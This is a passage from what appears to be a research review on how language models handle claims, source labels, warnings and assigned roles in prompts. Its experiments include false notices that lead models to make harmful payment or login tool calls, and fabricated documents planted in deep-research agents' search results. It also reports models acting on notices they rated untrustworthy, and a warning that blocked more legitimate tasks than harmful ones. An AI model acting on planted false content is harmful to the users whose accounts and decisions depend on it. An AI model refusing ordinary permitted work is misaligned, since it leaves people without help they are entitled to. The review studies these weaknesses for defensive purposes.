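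The same warning made almost no difference when the prompts contained no passage. Accuracy under voting changed by between −3 and +3 points, and every interval included zero. This fits the hypothesis that a warning works by making the model discount claims in the prompt. It is only a partial test, because the warning is about extra information and doesn't ask the model to take more care over the question itself.

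### Stated credibility and action

A warned model may say that a claim is doubtful and then act on it anyway. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same material to measure whether models doubted a claim and whether they acted on it. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a genuine one. Of the false notices, 79 resembled familiar scams, asking for login details or payments, and 117 gave wrong schedules, locations or procedures.

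Each test had two steps:

1. The model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7.
2. The user asked the model to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and updating a calendar.

A harmful action was a complete tool call that carried out the false notice's request. For genuine notices, the measure was how often the model completed the task correctly.

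The 44-word forewarning described urgent deadlines, account verification and fee payments as common means of fraud, and included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." It names the kinds of message to distrust, so it is more specific than a request to be careful, but it doesn't identify which notices are false.

Kanaan and colleagues compared the general warning with two "prebunks", longer messages that combined a warning with examples of misleading text and explained what was wrong with them. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used examples that gave the reader instructions, as the false notices did. A control message about as long as the prebunks discussed an unrelated topic.

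| Model | Harmful: unrelated text | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: report examples | Harmful: instruction examples | Genuine: no warning | Genuine: forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
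| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. Adding examples gave no further protection, even when they had the same form as the false notices.

The models often followed notices they had just rated untrustworthy. With no warning, they followed between 27% (Gemini) and 99% (Qwen) of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. The forewarning and both prebunks helped Qwen's ratings separate false notices from genuine ones, but its actions hardly changed. Across the five models, the prebunks lowered credibility ratings more than harmful actions, while the forewarning affected both about equally.

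Two further experiments suggest that the user's request matters more than how the model rates the notice. When Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam, the average rating fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. When the user forwarded the details and asked the model to handle them as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. The number of genuine tasks carried out fell by a similar proportion, so the models were no better at choosing when to act.

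Some of this behaviour is less strange than it looks, because an assistant could reasonably doubt a notice and still follow a user's explicit instruction, particularly if it also voices its doubts. Kanaan and colleagues didn't separate the cases where the assistant voiced doubts before or while acting from those where it didn't.

Asking a model for a rating also acted as a mild warning. Without it, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for requests involving login details or payments. Reminding a model of its own rating before it acted worked about as well as the forewarning on average. The reminder worked much better for Gemma-2-9B, cutting harmful actions to 56%, compared with 79% under the forewarning. A low rating evidently influences the action more if the prompt repeats it.

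These experiments measure actions, and the results may differ for factual answers. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a model has disregarded a source just because it says the source looks unreliable.

### Better discrimination or general distrust

One objection to warnings is that they make a model suspicious of everything. To test this, an experimenter has to show the warned model both true and false material. General distrust lowers the model's acceptance of both, while better discrimination widens the gap between how much true and how much false material it accepts.

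Kanaan and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. The first is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen genuine item a higher rating than a randomly chosen misleading one. Chance is 0.5. The second is the response criterion. If $H$ is the share of genuine items that a judge accepts and $F$ the share of misleading items that it accepts, the standard formula is

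$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. When the judge accepts less of everything, $c$ rises, even if it is no better at telling the two kinds of item apart.

They applied these measures in a separate experiment where three models rated public information and machine-written narratives. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the change in $c$.

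| Added text | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Bare forewarning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| General scepticism | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |
| Warning with fact-checked examples | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |
| Warning with machine-written examples | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
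| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |

The unrelated message made all three models slightly more distrustful than the bare forewarning did, so a fall in credibility ratings after a warning is weak evidence that the warning's meaning caused the fall. However, the bare forewarning improved discrimination in Gemma and Llama, while the unrelated message did not.

The instruction to be sceptical affected each model differently. GPT-OSS became much more distrustful and better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Llama's ratings of both kinds rose slightly, and Gemma changed little.

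However, a higher AUC here mostly means that a model is better at telling machine-written narratives from public guidance, not at telling true claims from false ones. Two annotators checked 150 of these narratives and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

The false notices give a clearer test, and their results partly support the objection. The forewarning reduced Gemini's harmful actions by 22 percentage points, but it also reduced correct actions on genuine notices by 41. With equal numbers of false and genuine notices, it would stop nearly two legitimate tasks for every harmful action it prevented. That might be acceptable for bank transfers, but not for calendar entries. The balance was better for Gemma-2-27B, whose harmful actions fell by 20 points and correct actions on genuine notices by 7.

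Gemini already refused every false request for login details or payments, so the whole improvement came from the notices about schedules, locations and procedures, where harmful actions fell from 48% to 12%. The forewarning asked the model to verify such claims through an official channel, but it had no tool for looking anything up, so it couldn't check whether an exam had really moved to another room, for example. A model that took the instruction literally would have to avoid acting on genuine notices too, which may explain Gemini's result.

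Becker and colleagues tested whether the warning made the copies distrust true passages. Under voting, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and every interval included zero. They conclude that the warning is safe to use without knowing whether the context is reliable. Under consensus, where the last speaker's answer counts, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 5 points on WinoGrande with true passages and 7 points with no passages, and both intervals excluded zero. These are two of 27 comparisons, so the losses may be due to chance.

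The models needed the passages most on the factual questions. On ETHICS, the copies were already near 90% accurate and gained nothing from true passages, so ignoring them would do little harm to their accuracy. On Complex Web Questions, showing all three copies a true passage raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points. The warning then lowered it by 4 points for Llama, 6 for GLM and 3 for GPT-OSS. None of these losses is statistically significant, but with only 98 questions the experiment couldn't rule out a loss of 9 to 15 points either. All three are in the direction the formula for $\Delta$ predicts when stored knowledge is right only about half the time.

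Taken at face value, these figures imply that the warning does more good than harm on factual questions only if more than about 16% of the passages are false for GPT-OSS, 35% for GLM and 50% for Llama. These thresholds are rough, but the warning could do net harm when most of the supplied documents are reliable.

### Why the results differ between models and wordings

The warning in Han and colleagues' experiment had hardly any effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but the forewarning in *Beyond Belief* cut the same model's harmful actions from about three quarters to about half. If small open models were generally unable to follow warnings, the forewarning would have had little effect too.

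Han and colleagues' warning applied only if the document appeared to be wrong, so the model had to notice an error before the warning had any effect. The warning also came after an instruction to answer from the document. Kanaan and colleagues' forewarning applied to every message of certain kinds, so a model could obey it without detecting anything false. That makes it easier for a weak model to follow, but it also gives the model a reason to reject genuine messages of the same kinds. Llama's completion rate on genuine tasks was 18 percentage points lower with the forewarning.

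The warning's effect also depends on the kind of false claim. In Gemma-2-27B, the forewarning, which named account verification and fee payments, reduced harmful actions from 34% to 6% on notices about those topics, but only from 98% to 82% on notices about schedules, locations and procedures. The two groups also differ in topic and in what the user stands to lose, so the wording may not fully explain the gap. But a model can recognise a request for a one-time passcode as suspicious from its form alone, and it can't identify a wrong room number that way.

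## What does naming a source or claiming expertise add?

Models usually give a claim in the prompt more weight when it has a source label and less when it comes with a warning. But the claim "Saturn has 285 confirmed moons" would change many models' answers even without "According to the Minor Planet Center" in front of it. An experiment that compares the labelled claim with no claim therefore measures the combined effect of the label and the claim.

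### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers each and asked for a reply in one short sentence. In one version of each question, a note at the start attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source". The table shows how often each model was wrong without the note, and how many of its right answers the note flipped.

| Model | Wrong without the note | Right answers flipped |
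|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

High accuracy without the note gave surprisingly little protection against flipping. Grok-4.20 was wrong on fewer than one in ten questions without the note, yet it had the highest flip rate. OLMo-3.1's flip rate means less than it seems, because random guessing between the two options would be wrong only 50% of the time. Many of its right answers were probably guesses, and following a hint is reasonable when guessing.

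These flip rates compare the labelled claim with no claim. To isolate the label's effect, Kumar and Chopra kept the wrong answer the same and changed the wording around it. In all five open models, a hedged note ("One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y") caused the fewest flips and the "verified source" note caused the most, although the wordings in between didn't always rank in order.

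For Gemma-4, most of the effect appeared only when the note mentioned verification. The hedged note raised the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 13%, and "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", which names no source, raised it to 21%. Both notes that mentioned a verified source raised it to about two thirds. Some of the 45-point jump from 21% may come from certainty, since "the answer is" is firmer than "it is strongly suggested".

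Models gave the endorsed wrong answer less often when Kumar and Chopra moved the attribution into a system message or a retrieved document.

| Model | Inserted note | System message | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

The OLMo rows are based on only 47 and 79 questions. Qwen3.5's 84.9% is also well above its 50.3% rate of wrong answers after a verified-source note in the main test. The exact rates evidently depend a lot on the choice of questions and the scoring, so the differences within each row are more informative than any single rate.

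### The same claim from a user

Many developers train models to resist sycophancy, so a model might reject a wrong answer from a user and still accept it from a source. When Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user claiming to be a domain expert, on the same 1,024 questions, the share of wrong answers changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
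|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Users who claimed expertise had almost no effect on Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4. Their effect was 75% as large as the source's in OLMo-3.1, 85% as large in Qwen3.5, and about equal to it in OLMo-2.

The two prompts differ in more than the speaker. The source note comes before the question and the user's claim comes after it, and the user's "I'm pretty sure" sounds less certain than a plain attribution. Kumar and Chopra therefore ran further tests on three models with the claim in the same place each time. They used three wordings:

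- **Direct:** the note cites a verified expert source, or the user says "I am an expert in this topic, and I am pretty sure".
- **Reported speech:** the note identifies the speaker as a verified expert source or as the user, then quotes exactly the same claim.
- **Fields:** the speaker and the claim appear as separate entries, and only the speaker's entry changes.

The table shows the gap between source and user in percentage points. A model counted as following the claim if it gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

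| Wording | Qwen3.5 | GPT-OSS | OLMo-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34.8 | 86.5 | 58.8 |
| Reported speech | 20.1 | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| Fields | 15.6 | 38.9 | 26.5 |

A gap remains when only the speaker changes, so models respond to who made the claim. Part of the larger gap under the direct wording probably comes from the user's hedging. In the other two wordings, the user no longer claims to be an expert, so those gaps reflect both the claim coming from a user and the lack of credentials. Moving the reported-speech note from after the answer options to before the question changed the gap by only one or two points.

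The gap shrinks by 42% from direct wording to reported speech in all three models, and by 55% from direct wording to fields. That is unusually close agreement for models from three different developers, and it would be good for another group to repeat the test. Kumar and Chopra also found that changing a model's internal activations could weaken its response to one speaker more than its response to the other.

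Earlier results on claimed expertise are mixed. Kumar and Chopra cite Wang and colleagues, who found that stated expertise alone had little effect and that first-person wording had more effect than third-person wording. They also cite Mammen and colleagues, who found that misleading endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise rose.

### A user who doesn't suggest an answer

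People also mention who they are without proposing an answer. This shouldn't change a factual answer, though it might reasonably change how simply the model explains it.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a first-person description of the user before questions from five factual datasets. They tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Some descriptions varied the user's authority, from high-school student to graduate student to established specialist. Others varied the user's reading level or credulity, or were unrelated to the question's subject. They conclude that such descriptions can make factual answers less reliable.

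However, the descriptions can contain clues to the answer. One question is where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, studied medicine. The graduate student is writing a thesis on "chronobiology research in German universities", which suggests a German university. The high-school student's description mentions no country. If a model does better with the graduate student, the word "German" could be the reason, rather than the student's authority. The tested models wrote most of the descriptions, with a separate set for each question, so other descriptions could contain similar clues.

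*Pushback in a Haystack* looks at users who repeat a false statement while asking for something else. In one prompt, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms related to the statement. In another, a professor asks for academic papers about it. In a third, the user just asks whether the statement is true. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into false statements in five languages and tested seven models.

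When asked for search terms or papers, the models disputed the false statement in 65.3% of responses. They generally did so less often than when asked directly whether it was true, so they sometimes left uncorrected an error they could recognise. Across languages, they disputed statements less often when the user said they had read them in a textbook than when the user said they came from a friend. The statement and the request stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the source label.

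The student and professor are harder to compare because they ask for different things. The professor may receive fewer explicit corrections because of the title, or because a request for papers gives the model fewer opportunities to make them.

*Pushback in a Haystack* found that 29.4% of responses to students and professors combined disagreement with some kind of affirmation, such as praise for the user's insight. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. A separate study with 300 people suggests that such ambiguous corrections can leave a misconception in place. A source label could therefore do harm by making the correction too gentle for the user to notice, even when the model doesn't adopt the false claim.

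### Institutions, individuals and repetition

In all of these experiments, models can draw on stored knowledge about the question. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed it by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and nothing but the sources indicated which was right. If $P(A)$ is the probability that a model assigns to the answer in table A, their measure of source preference is

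$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

A positive value means that table A's source added more support than table B's. Each pair of tables was shown in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

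The ranking of sources can be consistent even when the differences between them are small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, most of the label's effect came from having any source at all. Naming a government agency raised the probability of the agency's answer by 29.6 points when the competing table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when that table came from a social media user.

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a less trusted source could win by repetition. They set one table from a government agency against social media in three ways:

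- Two separate, identical tables came from two different users. This moved the models' preferences by 33.9 points on average, and all 13 now favoured social media.
- Two separate, identical tables came from the same user. This moved preferences by 30.0 points, and again all 13 favoured social media.
- One table listed both users as its sources. This moved preferences by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government agency.

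Repeating a claim adds evidence only when the repetition comes from a second, independent source. The models responded in nearly the opposite way. Repeating the table had a large effect even when it added no new source, while adding a source without repeating the table had a small effect.

This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that adding more paragraphs arguing for the same wrong option didn't consistently raise acceptance, but their prompts presented only one side. Repetition may matter more when two passages compete and the model has no knowledge of its own to decide between them.

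Schuster and colleagues also added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This shifted preferences back towards the more credible sources, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. In Gemma-3-4B, combining further training with a credibility prompt worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by nearly 80%.

Asking a model which source it considers more credible is a poor substitute for these tests. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in each of 13 models, a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated a significant preference for one source but significantly favoured the other when answering questions.

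When two tables conflict and neither has a named source, there is no way to know the answer, so "Can't be answered" is the most sensible option. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, 8 of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Adding sources had little effect on that probability in most models.

### Documents that look like research papers

An influential early study by Wan and colleagues (2024) found that a web page's relevance to the question affected models' answers much more than signs of credibility such as scientific references. Schuster and colleagues point out that the study examined which kinds of evidence models find convincing, but not which sources. Their own results show that the source affects the answer when tables are equally relevant, which doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

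Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how a document's style and the authority of its source affect deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. The documents came in four styles (research paper, blog, news article and social media post) and named institutions of high, medium or low authority. The researchers added these documents to the agents' search results and counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion.

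The tests covered six combinations of two open-source research programs and three language models, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. By default, they used three documents written in the style of a paper from a high-authority institution.

| What changes | Version | Six open set-ups (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | High | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
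| | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open set-ups, style mattered more than the institution, with a gap of 23.5 points between papers and posts and 14.8 between high and low authority. For Gemini, authority mattered more, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for style. Zhu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as broadly similar. The effects do go in the same direction, but anyone deciding which cue to worry about would reach a different conclusion from each set.

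In this experiment, rewriting a post as a research paper probably adds methods, numbers and other details, which would be evidence for the conclusion if they were real. The change in style may therefore alter the argument even though the claim stays the same. Blogs also had more influence than news articles in both columns, which is hard to explain by credibility, because most readers would trust a news report more. Perhaps blogs spend more space on the argument.

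These results weaken the older idea that a document's influence on a model depends mainly on its relevance and little on its presentation. All the false documents addressed the task, yet their influence varied a great deal. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues tested a relevant but doubtful source against a credible but less relevant one, so it remains uncertain which cue would influence newer models more.

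In the open set-ups, adding more documents after the first made little difference. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion was 0% with no added documents, 54.7% with one and 58.3% with five. Gemini's share was lower with one document, at 27%, but reached 54% with three.

### Authority and evidence together

Good sources usually come with good evidence, so it is hard to tell from ordinary documents which of the two a model responds to. Qi and Lerman (2026) varied them separately in *Confident but Conflicted*, using 12 health claims. Some were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break human DNA. Others were overstated, and the rest were reasonable but stated in absolute terms, such as the claim that static stretching before exercise provides no benefit.

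The experiment had four steps:

1. A model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale.
2. The same model wrote a statement contradicting its own position.
3. A prompt attributed that statement to one of four sources and cited one of four kinds of evidence for it.
4. The model rated the original claim again.

The sources were an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University and the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200.

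Qi and Lerman summarise the results with a measure they call Trust Elasticity. Let $s_0$ be the first rating and $s_1$ the second, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. Let $a$ and $e$ be the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. Then

$$TE = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e},$$

where $d$ is $+1$ if the first rating was neutral or lower and $-1$ if it was higher. The sign makes TE positive whenever the model moves towards the opposing statement. A negative TE means that the model moved further away from it, which is called backfire.

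The problem is that TE's denominator is larger for stronger sources and evidence. If a model moves two points towards the opposing statement every time, its TE is 2 for the Reddit user with the pilot study and 0.125 for the WHO with the randomised trial. It appears 16 times more responsive to the weakest case, although it treats both the same. Some rows in the results for Grok-3 show 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improves, which are the values a constant two-point shift would produce.

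The appendix gives the unscaled shifts for each level of authority, averaged over the kinds of evidence. On the clearly false claims, all four models moved further towards agreement as the source became more authoritative, and the shift was between one and two points when the source was the WHO. Qi and Lerman say that these claims have near-zero TE and that the models are immune to persuasion on them. But a shift of 1.5 points at the WHO level averages out to a TE of only about 0.2, so the division hides much of the movement. A model that began at "Strongly Disagree" would still disagree after a shift of this size, but less firmly.

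For the absolute claims, the appendix reports that ratings fell as authority rose, by up to three points in Llama-3.3-70B, and calls this backfire. The main text correctly counts the same shifts as persuasion. The models had mostly agreed with these claims at first, so the opposing statement argued for a lower rating and succeeded when the rating fell. The appendix plots $s_1 - s_0$ without the sign correction. With the correction, more authoritative sources were more persuasive on the absolute claims as well as on the false ones.

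The results for overstated claims are harder to interpret. The lines for three of the four models are flat or fall slightly, but any increases on some claims would cancel decreases on others in an uncorrected average.

Another measure in the appendix avoids both problems. It uses only the two weaker kinds of evidence and counts how often a professor or the WHO shifted the model's rating more, in either direction, than the Reddit user or the dietitian did. Across the 12 claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o, but only 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama. Ties count against authority, as do cases where the less authoritative source had already moved the model as far as it could go. For example, Llama changed its rating of the stretching claim by six points, the maximum possible, when the Reddit user cited the pilot study, so the WHO could not cause a larger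 shift.

That is a very large response to an anonymous stranger and 24 people. It suggests that some models change their answers when challenged, almost regardless of who challenges them, though Qi and Lerman did not test an opposing statement without a source.

Their results are less informative about the quality of evidence. The appendix has no chart of unscaled shifts for it, and the evidence sentences often don't make clear which claim they support. For the stretching claim, the strongest one reports "a direct causal link" between stretching and athletic performance and injury, which is consistent with both the original claim and the opposing one.

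### When deference is reasonable

Changing an answer because of a source isn't always a mistake. Whether it helps depends on which is right more often, the model or the source, as with a warning that makes the model discount true and false passages equally. If a question has two possible answers and the model's errors are independent of the source's, the model should follow whichever is more reliable. This rule will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one and still improve accuracy overall.

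Without a note, GPT-5.4 answered 92.1% of the trivia questions correctly, so on a question of average difficulty it should follow a source that is right 99% of the time. But anyone can type "verified source". If a share $g$ of the notes with this label come from such a source and the rest are deliberate falsehoods, a labeled note is right with probability $0.99g$. GPT-5.4 should then follow it only if more than 93% of the labels are genuine. The threshold is much lower on questions where the model's confidence is low.

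Kumar and Chopra's verified source is right half the time, because it endorses each of the two answers once. The models saw each prompt separately, so they couldn't have discovered this. The flip rates measure how much weight models put on a label they can't verify, but not how well they would use a source with a known record.

Gemini-3.1-Pro's flip rate of 0.6% is also hard to interpret, because a model could get this result either by carefully weighing each note against strong knowledge or by ignoring every note, true or false. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests measure both how often models reject false claims and how often they use correct ones, but their own results include no correction rates for the notes that endorse the right answer.

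A named source is better than an anonymous "verified" one because someone can check it. The Minor Planet Center publishes its announcements, so a model with a search tool can look for the one about Saturn. The model can also check whether the source is an authority on the question. An organisation that tracks moons, for example, has no special knowledge of drug dosages.

Models don't always check information, even when they can. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search tools all classified it as misleading when asked to verify it. Research agents running on three of those models still endorsed the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of cases under the default settings. In one of the two research programs, adding an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other reliable evidence supported it reduced endorsements from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending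 on the model.

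## Does telling the model who it is change what it says is true?

A role such as "You are a rigorous planetary astronomer" contains no answer or claim for the model to evaluate, but it might still make the model's answers more accurate. A language model learns to continue a text in keeping with whoever seems to have written it, and experts are right about their subjects more often than other people.

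### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, turned this idea into a hypothesis about training data. They treat the data as the work of many "agents", such as a health agency or a conspiracy website, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, but the truthful ones tend to share features such as formal language and agreement on certain facts. A model could therefore group them into a "truthful persona". It would then infer from a prompt which group the text came from and answer as that group would.

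Part of the evidence comes from Alpaca, an early open assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier was first trained on Alpaca's internal state to predict, after the model had read a question but before it had answered, whether the answer would be true. Its F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

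Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 31.7% of its answers true before this training and 58.0% after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 6.7%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. The true training answers contained little that could help with the test questions, so Alpaca apparently already had many true answers that it wasn't giving. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues point out is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a second set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%.

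To control who wrote the training data, a small model was trained from scratch on equations labelled with the agent who wrote them. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. Whichever agent the prompt named, classifiers reading the model's internal state just before it answered recovered the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the result of an unrelated operation. The model had apparently worked out both answers and used the agent's name to pick one.

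If larger models do something similar, giving a model a role would only select among answers it has already stored, and would matter most on questions where the training data contains both a true answer and a popular false one. But the toy model is very different from a commercial assistant, and none of these experiments tests a role prompt. Joshi and colleagues only cite earlier work in which a professor persona made models more truthful.

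### Early gains and developers' advice

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported large gains from roles in GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. The method adds a short exchange before each question, in which the user assigns a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, and the model accepts it. The researchers picked the model's reply from several samples. The table shows the percentage of right answers on six of the twelve benchmarks, alongside results for the instruction "Let's think step by step".

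| Task | No role | Step by step | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

GPT-3.5 gained by far the most on the first three tasks, the only ones where it didn't write out its working by default. The researchers conclude that the role triggers step-by-step reasoning. Expertise is unlikely to explain the coin result, because the role there was the coin itself. The role for the letters task also gave the model an extra explanation of the procedure.

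On the maths problems, the role added about 10 points, while the step-by-step instruction added almost nothing. But the researchers tailored the roles to each kind of task and used the same step-by-step sentence for all of them, so the comparison favours the roles. Scores on the two common-sense sets, which are closest to factual questions, rose by 2.7 points and 1 point.

AI developers also recommended giving models roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's advice to "assign a role" and OpenAI's suggested prompt "You are a world-class Python developer." Anthropic listed "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of roles in its guide for Claude, with legal analysis and financial modelling as examples. In *Prompting best practices*, a newer guide with an example for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic makes the more modest claim that a role "focuses Claude's behavior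 and tone".

### Tests on questions with an answer key

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) put 162 roles into the system prompts of models from four families and asked the models 2,410 factual questions. The roles covered six types of personal relationship and eight fields of expertise. Adding a role didn't improve accuracy.

When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose significantly. Automatic methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Luck could explain much of the first result, so it doesn't show that the right role would help if someone could find it. If each of 162 roles had an independent 5% chance of getting a hard question right by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be above 99.9%. Answers under different roles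 aren't independent, but picking the best of so many still makes a lot of luck look like skill. Zheng and colleagues say that the effect of each role may be largely random.

In December 2025, Basil and colleagues published a test of six newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used all 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

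The expert roles described a "world-class expert" in the question's subject, in a neighbouring field (for a physics question, a mathematician) or in an unrelated field (an economist). Three other roles implied little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

No expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineer role raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit, so Basil and colleagues suspect the gains are a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

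These results are stronger evidence against large, general gains than against small ones. The 95% confidence interval for the engineer's effect runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points, and with intervals that wide, a comparison could easily miss a real gain of two or three points. Every condition, including the baseline, also used the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," so the test measures what a particular kind of expert adds to a general claim of intelligence. This probably doesn't fully explain the lack of gains, because Zheng and colleagues used a control condition with no role and found no improvement either.

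Roles raised the results on some questions and lowered them on others, sometimes dramatically, but the averages hardly changed. This fits the hypothesis that roles mostly change answers when the model is nearly undecided.

### Does an expert role lower accuracy?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report a more negative result in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro's easier predecessor, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest expert role and 66.3% with the longest. Accuracy fell in all four groups of subjects.

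The researchers suggest that a role switches the model into an instruction-following mode and takes capacity away from recalling facts. They acknowledge that this is only a possible explanation, but it fits their findings that longer roles did more harm and that models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy.

The drop could also occur if the role simply made the model guess more often. MMLU questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. If a role led the model to guess on about 8% of questions of average difficulty, accuracy would fall from 71.6% to 68.0%. Any disturbance to a mostly correct model can spoil more answers than it can fix, so showing that expertise or instruction-following is responsible would require a comparison with filler text of the same length.

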